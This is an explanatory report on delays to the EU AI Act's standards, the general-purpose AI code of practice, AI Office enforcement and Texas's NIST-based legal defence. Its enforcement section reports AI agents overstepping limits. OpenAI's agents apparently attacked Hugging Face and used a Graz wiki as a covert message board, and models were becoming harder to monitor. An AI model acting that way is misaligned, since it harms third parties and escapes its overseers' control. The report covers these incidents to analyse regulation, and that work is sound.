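EN 18286 covers only one of the ten subjects on which the European Commission requested standards for the AI Act. Standards for the other nine were delayed, which was one reason legislators postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI, such as software that screens CVs, marks exams or assesses loan applications.

### Two missed deadlines

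Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, and from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards from CEN and CENELEC |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
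| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request and extends the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt a faster procedure |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk rules |
| 16 and 29 June 2026 | Parliament, then the Council, approve the postponement |
| 8 July 2026 | Date of Regulation 2026/1744, published in the Official Journal on 24 July |
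| October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes the first standard to take legal effect |
| 2 December 2027 | New date for high-risk uses such as hiring and biometrics |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Sources differ on when the EU adopted the regulation. The research service gives 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal dates it 8 July and shows that Parliament did not vote until mid-June. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have applied.

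The first deadline was always ambitious. The Commission made its request more than a year before the AI Act became law, so the experts started from a bill that could still change. CEN and CENELEC approved the project on quality management only in October 2024, six months before the standards were due. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen EU officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission later described the main problems as the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

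In late October 2026 the standards on the other nine subjects were still unfinished:

- risk management
- data quality and governance
- record-keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment

A company that sells a hiring tool therefore still has no harmonised standard for testing whether the tool is accurate or biased.

### Why AI standards are slow to write

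JTC 21, the committee that writes the standards, has hundreds of experts from 35 countries, according to Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, which calls it the largest and most inclusive committee that anyone in the field has seen. Its members have to reach broad consensus on a subject that even a small committee would have found difficult.

The Commission assesses drafts against a checklist that calls for reproducible tests with objectively verifiable results to show compliance. Engineers can usually design such tests for a lift cable, because two samples of the same steel break at nearly the same load. But many AI systems give different answers to the same question, and even a consistent system can do well on one set of questions and badly on the next. Suppose a program that summarises CVs invents a qualification in 2% of cases, and a standard allows at most two such errors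 in a test of 100 CVs. By chance alone, the program would pass about 68% of the time and fail the rest. A test with 10,000 CVs would be more reliable, but somebody would have to check every summary.

Some requirements have no established test. For example, the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and overrule it. To test this for a hiring tool, a tester could give recruiters some deliberately bad recommendations and count how many they reject. But the result would depend on the recruiters' training and workload as well as on the tool, and the checklist calls for requirements on the product itself. Publishing a test also makes it less informative, since providers can adjust their systems to pass it.

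Fundamental rights are even harder to express as a number. Under EU discrimination law, an employer may use a neutral criterion that puts one group at a disadvantage if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.70 might therefore be lawful for one job and unlawful for another, depending on the employer's justification, which the ratio does not measure.

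Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. These requirements conflict when experts consider setting a minimum ratio. Setting it at 0.80 would mean deciding what counts as discrimination, while letting each provider choose a ratio would leave the most important choice open. The planned solution avoids this conflict by having standards prescribe only how a provider justifies its thresholds, but an authority will find it harder to check a justification than a number.

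The Commission acknowledged part of the difficulty in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), writing that including fundamental rights in a product safety law might appear to be "a new challenge". Two months before the Commission made its request, Galvagna had argued in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seemed to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to make decisions about rights. EN 18286 probably came first partly because it deals mostly with procedures, which raise fewer of these questions.

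### The shortcut of October 2025

After experts draft a standard, CEN and CENELEC normally put it through a public enquiry, in which national members vote on the draft and anyone interested can comment through them. The experts then revise the text, and the members hold a formal vote on the final version.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. The two organisations asked the committee to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, the standard could be published without a formal vote. The experts would then address any enquiry comments in the next version, which they would start preparing immediately after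 publication.

The second measure carries more risk. Suppose the Danish member supports a draft on accuracy but points out that its test leaves out people with foreign accents. The experts could correct this before the formal vote under the normal procedure, but under the faster one CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with a known fault. The Commission could still refuse to cite it in the Official Journal, so the Commission's review becomes much more important when there is no formal vote.

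Smith describes heated debates among the experts about working methods, participation rules and governance, and attributes them to a conflict between meeting the August 2026 deadline and writing sound standards with broad support. The October measures affected all three. An expert who had worked on a draft for years might now have to wait for a few colleagues to finish it before commenting.

CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the public enquiry remained open to everyone. They had also consulted the organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups. EN 18286 still went through a final vote, so it is not yet known whether the shortcut produces worse standards.

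### Common specifications, the fallback that the Commission has not used

Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to write its own detailed requirements, called common specifications. Companies that follow them get the same presumption of conformity as they would from a harmonised standard. The Commission may write them if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or produce standards that depart from the request or do too little to address fundamental rights, provided that no suitable harmonised standard is in the Official Journal or likely to appear there within a reasonable period.

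Common specifications are somewhat stricter than harmonised standards, because a provider that does not follow them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. They are also temporary, since the Commission has to repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

CEN and CENELEC had missed their deadline by August 2025, so the Commission could have made a good case for using Article 41 to adopt common specifications. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning to do so "at this stage". It said it was concerned about the delay, might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate. It appears to have adopted none since.

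The Commission's stated reason was that standardisation captures the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. There is also a practical reason, which is that a few officials would have had to solve measurement problems that hundreds of experts had failed to solve. But guidance is a poor substitute, because it does not create a presumption of conformity. A company that sells face recognition systems, for example, could not use it to avoid assessment by a notified body.

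### How the new dates came about

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have delayed the high-risk rules until the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Companies would then have had six months to comply for uses such as hiring and 12 months for AI in regulated products. Without that confirmation, the rules would still have applied from 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

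Parliament and the Council rejected this mechanism in favour of fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The fixed dates are the latest start dates that the Commission's proposal allowed, so legislators gave up the chance of an earlier start in return for certainty. They probably gave up little, because starting the hiring rules even a few weeks early would have required the Commission to confirm by May 2027 that the tools were available.

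The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, and the standards could be late again. EN 18286 took about eleven and a half months from the start of its public enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. At that speed, a standard would have to enter its enquiry by about 18 December 2026 to be cited by 2 December 2027, and even then companies would have no time to adapt to it. Skipping the formal vote could save a few months, but those were also the months when the experts could revise the draft of EN 18286.

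### Was the delay justified?

Legislators explained in the regulation that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also blamed member states for being slow to set up their authorities and the framework for conformity assessment.

The second reason matters most for biometric systems. Without the relevant harmonised standards, a provider of face recognition must have its system assessed by a notified body. If no notified body could take the work, the provider would have no lawful way to put a new system on the market, however careful it had been. Postponing the rules was a reasonable answer to that problem.

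A company that sells hiring software has a weaker case, because it assesses its own product with or without standards. It can still object that nobody has told it what "an appropriate level of accuracy" is, and that it could be fined for guessing wrong. Small companies would find this especially hard, since they cannot easily pay lawyers and engineers to work out an answer.

Many of the duties are clear without a standard, such as keeping technical documentation, building in automatic logs and registering the system in the EU database. An authority could also have checked whether a provider had looked for bias at all, even if it could not say which impact ratio was acceptable. The EU's data protection law has required "appropriate" security since 2018, and authorities have fined companies for obvious failures without a harmonised standard to define the word.

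Standards under the AI Act are also meant to be voluntary, but if companies cannot reasonably comply until the standards exist, the standards are close to compulsory in practice. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president, similarly notes that under EU product law in general, following a harmonised standard can be the only practical way for a company to show that it complies.

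The delay lasts 16 months for people who apply for jobs or loans. Euronews (2025) reported in November that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted it. Applicants still have rights under data protection and discrimination law, but they have to wait for the AI Act's requirement that employers tell them about high-risk AI, which would make those rights easier to use.

For some systems, the effect will last much longer. A system that is on the market before the new date has to meet the high-risk requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep using it for years without its provider ever assessing it under the Act. Moving the date extended this exemption to every system that companies bring to market in the extra 16 months.

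Legislators could have applied the clear duties from August 2026 and postponed only those that depend on standards or notified bodies. This would have been more complicated, and companies might have had to revise their documentation once the standards arrived. But it would have been better than postponing everything, because authorities and companies would have gained experience with the simpler duties first.

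In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the postponement from the opposite direction, arguing that the requirements for high-risk AI are excessive and that the EU delayed them without fixing them. If that is right, companies will make the same complaints in 2027. The late standards do not show whether the requirements are excessive, though, since a reasonable requirement can also be hard to turn into a test.

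### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, objects to how CEN and CENELEC write standards as well as to how long they take. Both are private organisations, and they do not publish the minutes of JTC 21's meetings or a list of its members. Their code of conduct forbids experts who use information from the meetings from revealing other participants' names or employers without consent.

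There was no public list of members, so CEO identified 143 through its own research, and Euronews (2025) reported the breakdown that January. Companies accounted for 54 of the members and consultancies for 24, together 55% of the total. The company members included four each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon. Civil society made up 9%, or about 13 people, roughly as many as these four American companies had together. Academics made up another 16%.

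CEO's count is incomplete, because the Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, CEO missed 57 of them, and the corporate share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of those 57 worked for companies or consultancies, to about 68%, if all of them did.

In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry still had the majority of experts, but in February 2026 it cited a survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The survey results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many experts replied or who counted as independent.

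The survey and CEO's count may be compatible. If the 24 consultants in CEO's count are classed as independent rather than corporate, the companies' share drops from 55% to 38%. Which figure is more accurate depends on whom the consultants work for. CEO wants them to disclose their clients, and the Commission says the platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

Headcounts are also an imperfect measure of influence, because national standards organisations, not individual experts, vote on a standard. But the experts write the text, and a large company can pay an employee to attend every meeting, which few charities can afford.

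The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that the work is highly technical and that companies are the main users of standards. It also points out that other interests hold important positions. An organisation for small businesses chairs the working group responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness.

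The EU pays some of these organisations to take part in standardisation. The trade union confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million, for work on all kinds of standards, not only those for AI. The Commission concedes that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process. One of them, the environmental coalition ECOS, seems mainly to monitor the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

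### The Ombudsman's inquiry

CEO complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. Its main legal argument relied on the Court of Justice's rulings that harmonised standards form part of EU law. CEO argued that the public should therefore know who writes them, and that the Commission should apply rules on openness, balance and conflicts of interest like those for its own expert groups.

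When Anjinho opened the inquiry in September, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the standards' content or for how the standards bodies produce it. That statement seemed hard to reconcile with the case law, which requires the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

The Commission then accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote, and its AI Office reviews the finished standards. But it refused to treat the drafting documents as public. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the Court's ruling on free access does not cover drafts, minutes or lists of members. It also argued that disclosing preparatory material would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

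CEN and CENELEC pointed to their public enquiry and said they had informed the public about the AI standards more than usual. For example, they run a website on the work, and the task group on inclusiveness has a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

The Commission is probably right that a draft is not yet law, but the experts have already made many of the important choices by the time it reaches the public enquiry. A civil society group that sees only the result cannot tell who argued for what. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) noted in April that the Court had not decided whether the public has a right to the minutes and membership lists.

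The Commission's objection to applying the rules for expert groups to JTC 21 is only partly convincing. Members of expert groups have to declare that they have no conflict of interest, and this rule would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the rule on conflicts, but it is not a reason to reject disclosure, since an engineer from Microsoft can name her employer and still take part. The Commission also worried about the standards bodies' business model, which relies on selling standards, but publishing a list of members would not make the standards free.

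Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open.

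The decision clears the Commission, but it does not show that JTC 21 is balanced or that its standards are good. The Ombudsman's remit covers EU institutions, so she could not have ordered CEN and CENELEC to publish anything, and her recommendations to the Commission are not binding. The Commission has more influence over the two bodies because it writes the requests for standards and provides some of the funding. Its request for the AI standards already requires them to report every six months on how they involve different groups. The Commission could also require them to publish each expert's employer and each consultant's clients, although they are free to turn down a request. To apply that requirement to the nine unfinished subjects, the Commission would have to amend the current request again before the experts finish.

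## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI but not those on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can perform many tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have no harmonised standard to follow, but they can sign a voluntary code of practice. The legal duties behind the code apply to every provider, whether or not it signs.

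### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to nearly all providers of general-purpose models. Article 55 adds duties for the few whose models pose a "systemic risk".

| Duty | Article | Who owes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document how the provider trained and tested the model, and give this to the AI Office on request | 53 | All providers, except those of open-source models without systemic risk |
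| Inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits | 53 | The same |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53 | All providers |
| Publish a summary of the training content | 53 | All providers |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | 55 | The same |
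| Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | 55 | The same |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack | 55 | The same |

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The EU's list of systemic risks is also broader than California's. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

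For models that were on the market before August 2025, the AI Office can enforce the rules only from August 2027, as the trade agency Portugal Global explained when the code came out.

Several of the duties are open-ended. For example, "without undue delay" could mean a day or a month. The code replaces it with deadlines for a first report, which vary with the harm. A signatory has two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

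### Who wrote the code

Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage codes of practice that cover these duties, and it may invite providers to help draw them up. Civil society groups, academics and other companies may support the work. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then assess whether the code is adequate. Companies had a reason to cooperate, because the Commission could have set common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by August 2025.

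Thirteen independent experts wrote the text with input from more than 1,000 interested parties. Companies therefore had less direct control than they do in CEN and CENELEC's committee, where their employees help write the standards. The experts produced three drafts, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months late. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the code is meant to help providers meet their existing obligations without adding new ones.

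The Commission and the AI Board later confirmed that the code was adequate. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code's three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and the safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55.

### Who signed and who refused

Euronews counted 26 companies among the first to sign in August 2025. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed despite its concern that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

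Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called other parts of the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and considered the copyright rules an overreach.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The second objection is hard to assess in general. Article 55 does not mention a five-day deadline or a risk committee, but any document that turns a broad duty into specific steps will contain details that the law leaves out. The objection would be stronger against a measure that served none of the Act's duties.

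The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are also missing from the list, but they still have the same duties for any model they place on the EU market.

### Whether companies weakened the code

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued that the drafting process favoured large technology companies. Model providers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting, while most other participants had far less opportunity to discuss the text.

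The main dispute over substance was about fundamental rights. The third draft moved risks such as large-scale discrimination to a list that providers only had to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made an intended obligation optional. The final code requires signatories to analyse four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they decide whether any is serious enough to analyse in full.

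It is harder to show that lobbying caused the change. The experts may have thought that a developer cannot reliably measure discrimination until it knows how others will use its model. Companies stood to gain from a shorter list and had better access to the experts, so their influence is a plausible explanation, but nobody outside the process can tell how much it mattered.

Defenders of the process can reply that the companies know how to test frontier models, and that a code written without them might have been impractical and unsigned. The final text does contain demanding measures. For example, signatories must use independent outside evaluators unless their model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the code's process, or they cannot find anyone qualified. SB 53 only requires developers to describe their approach to using outside evaluators.

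The number of signatures is weaker evidence for this defence, since companies would also readily sign an undemanding code. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the code made some real demands, but it does not show that the experts struck the right balance on rights.

The code also keeps much of the evidence from the public. Signatories have to give the AI Office their full safety frameworks and a report on each model, but they publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Campaigners who suspect that a company has broken its commitments will therefore often have less evidence than the AI Office.

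### What a signature is worth

Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act. To do so, it must follow the code as well as sign it. Even then, it gets no presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can provide. The European Parliament's research service noted that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

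Suppose the AI Office doubts that a developer properly tested its model for dangerous cyberattack capabilities. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard on testing, the AI Office would bear the burden of proof. A developer that followed the code can point to its measures on testing, but this does not shift the legal burden. The difference may be small in practice, because the Commission has called the code adequate and would struggle to argue that a company was wrong to follow it.

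The Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and has said it will focus on whether they follow the code. When it sets fines under Article 101, it must take into account commitments made in a code.

A provider that does not sign has to demonstrate to the Commission that it complies through "alternative adequate means". xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta for everything the code covers. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its own measures with the code and explain the gaps. It also warns that the provider may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works.

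A signatory that breaks the code does not automatically breach the Act, but it loses its easiest way of proving compliance and must show that it met its legal duty in some other way. California's SB 53 is stricter on this point, since a large developer breaks the law whenever it departs from its own framework.

### From Article 55 to a company's managers

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but does not specify who in the company should do so. Commitment 8 of the code fills this gap. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the commitment and focuses on Measure 8.1 because providers most need clarification there. Measure 8.1 requires a provider to define and assign four responsibilities. The last column of the table gives examples of evidence that the AI Office could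 request.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it | Possible evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risks | A committee of the board | Minutes of the meeting that discussed a release |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The head of research or of product | The record of who approved the release, and on what grounds |
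| Risk support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer who does not run the business that creates the risk | Warnings to the risk owners, and their replies |
| Risk assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process works | The head of internal audit | The latest audit report |

The division is meant to ensure that the person who wants to release a model is not the only one who judges whether it is safe. The European Commission analysis compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist for Measure 8.1.

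Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a safety team that must wait for spare chips may not finish its tests before release. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy "risk culture", which is much harder for outsiders to check.

Under Measure 1.1, the provider has to describe in its safety framework how it has divided these responsibilities, and it gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. Suppose a framework names a chief risk officer, but an employee reports that the officer also runs product launches. The AI Office can ask the company for the officer's job description and for the approvals of its last three models. The Commission can also interview staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

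If the report turns out to be true, the company has departed from Measure 8.1. The Commission could not fine it for that alone, because Article 55 does not require a chief risk officer. The Commission would have to show that the company's work on systemic risks was inadequate, and the officer's conflict of interest would be part of the evidence. But if the company answered the Commission that the officer had no role in product launches, the Commission could fine it for the false answer.

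The code improves on the arrangement in the California dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI wrote the framework, interpreted it and ran the tests. Signatories to the code also write their own frameworks, but an authority receives the full text and can test whether the company's account is accurate.

### What the AI Office can demand

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Commission's main powers over providers of general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office.

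| Article | Power |
| --- | --- |
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also impose fines for refusing access to a model or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) therefore advises companies to check that their answers are accurate before sending them.

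According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents it has received are insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets the rules for these evaluations. The Commission can demand the source code, the model's weights and at least the same access as the provider's own staff. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing, which makes it harder for the provider to prepare its model for the test.

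The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, but it must consider whether they have had a contract with the provider or one of its competitors in the previous 12 months. This avoids some of the problems in New York City and in ISO/IEC 42001 certification, where the company chooses and pays its auditor.

Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. It has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine.

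It is less certain whether the AI Office has the staff to use these powers. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. Fortune reported that it was adding 38 people to monitor companies. An open letter signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, urged the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' declarations on matters such as computing power and test results. Its signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on these declarations.

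### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. The Office asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55.

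The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They included developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a request gets another, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

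OpenAI and Anthropic were the most obvious subjects for an investigation, since their systems had broken into other organisations. OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act of its attack on Hugging Face, as Euractiv reported earlier, although it did not have to report the attack to California. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had also reported that its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission would not tell journalists when that report arrived, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

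Both companies at first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission asked the companies for more information. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

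On 4 December, Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had announced no fine and had not ordered any company to restrict or recall a model.

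### Whether the Act covers tests that go wrong

Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic faces the objection that the incidents happened during testing. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers conclude the Act does not cover the incidents.

The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little purpose if nothing a company did before release counted. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks another company's servers is plainly operating outside the laboratory, though its developer did not intend a real-world test. The Commission's position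 is stronger for any incident that involved a model already on sale in the EU, because the exemption no longer applies to that model.

OpenAI could also argue that a fine for what it did in July would be retroactive. When its agents attacked Hugging Face that month, Article 55 already applied to new models, but the Commission could not fine their providers until 2 August. The Commission could avoid this argument by relying on what the companies did after that date, such as continuing to test their agents with inadequate safeguards or giving misleading answers to its requests. Its questions in November about what they had changed since the incidents would help it build that case.

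## Following a standard as a legal defence in Texas, Colorado and the courts

A law can reward companies for following a standard without requiring them to do so. The EU's presumption of conformity works this way. American legislators sometimes offer an affirmative defence instead, which is a fact that defeats or reduces liability if the defendant proves it, even if the accusation is true. Ohio adopted one for cybersecurity in 2018. The law does not require businesses to follow a security framework, but a business that was following a recognised one when hackers stole its customers' data can use the defence against lawsuits that accuse it of inadequate security.

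Texas and Colorado both passed AI laws containing defences that refer to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. The Texas law has been in force since January 2026. Colorado dropped its defence before any company had reason to use it.

### Why it is hard to "comply" with the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It has four functions. "Govern" covers policies, training and responsibilities, and "map" covers a system's purpose and the people it could affect. "Measure" covers tests and other ways to track risks, and "manage" covers decisions about which risks to deal with and how. Each function contains categories and subcategories. For example, one subcategory of "map" is that the organisation has determined and documented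 how much risk it will tolerate.

NIST does not specify how much risk a company should tolerate under its AI Risk Management Framework. One lender could accept an impact ratio of 0.70 for women and another could require 0.90, and both could be following the framework. NIST also writes that the actions it lists "do not constitute a checklist", and it lets organisations choose among the categories, so nobody can say how many of them a company must apply to comply. ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to use as evidence because it has fixed requirements that a certifier can check.

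It is also uncertain how much the framework improves AI systems. In 2023 NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work. The agency is now revising the text. The online edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) notes that the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. One current category concerns workforce diversity, so a company that follows the framework today may be doing work that the next version leaves out.

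### What the Texas law bans

Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) in June 2025, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. The act applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in Texas, does business there or makes products that Texans use. Most of its bans depend on intent. For example, it bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. A disparate impact, such as a low impact ratio, does not by itself prove that intent.

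Only the attorney general can sue under these rules. Consumers can complain through the attorney general's website. A complaint lets the office demand information about the system, including its training data, known limitations and any measures of its performance.

Before suing, the attorney general must notify the company in writing which provisions it has allegedly violated, and then wait 60 days. The attorney general cannot sue at all if the company does the following within that time:

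- cures the violation;
- states in writing that it has done so, with documents to show how;
- changes its internal policies where necessary to prevent another violation.

A company that does not cure the violation faces a civil penalty.

| Type of violation | Penalty |
| --- | --- |
| One that the court considers curable, or a breach of the company's written statement about the cure | $10,000 to $12,000 per violation |
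| One that the court considers uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 per violation |
| One that continues | $2,000 to $40,000 per day |

The attorney general can also ask for a court order to stop further violations. If a court finds that a licensed business has broken the law, and the attorney general recommends further action, the licensing agency can suspend or revoke the business's licence and fine it up to $100,000. For a lender that cannot operate without a licence, suspension or revocation is probably a greater threat than the penalty.

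### What a defendant in Texas has to prove

Following NIST's guidance is not a defence in itself. Under section 552.105(e), a court may not hold a company liable if the company discovered the violation in one of four ways:

1. through feedback from a developer, deployer or other person who believes that a violation has occurred;
2. through testing, including red-teaming;
3. by following guidelines from state agencies;
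4. through an internal review, provided that the company "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risks.

The framework matters only for the last of these. A company whose engineers find the violation in a bias test needs no framework at all. (A separate defence protects a company if someone else used its system in a prohibited way.)

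The Generative AI Profile is a slightly odd document for the statute to name. According to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, it is a July 2024 supplement about the particular risks of generative AI. A model that scores loan applications is usually not generative, so a lender would do better to rely on the main NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, which should both count as recognised frameworks. The statute does not define substantial compliance, which helps the defendant, because a company that has applied most of a framework's categories and can explain the omissions has a reasonable argument that it complied.

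More seriously, the defence does not require the company to fix a violation it finds, and it sets no deadline for finding one. Read literally, it would let a company discover a violation, continue it and still escape liability. The company could even claim that the attorney general's notice was "feedback" from someone who believes that a violation has occurred. A court would probably reject both readings, because the penalties would then apply to very little, but the text does not clearly rule them out.

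The defence also fits poorly with a ban on intentional discrimination, because people usually know their own intentions without an internal review. It makes more sense for a large company, where a review might reveal that one manager had deliberately designed a model to exclude a group. Texas also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise, but none of the bans depends on whether the defendant was careful. Both provisions would be more useful in a law against careless discrimination, such as the one Colorado had passed a year earlier.

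### How Colorado adopted a defence and dropped it

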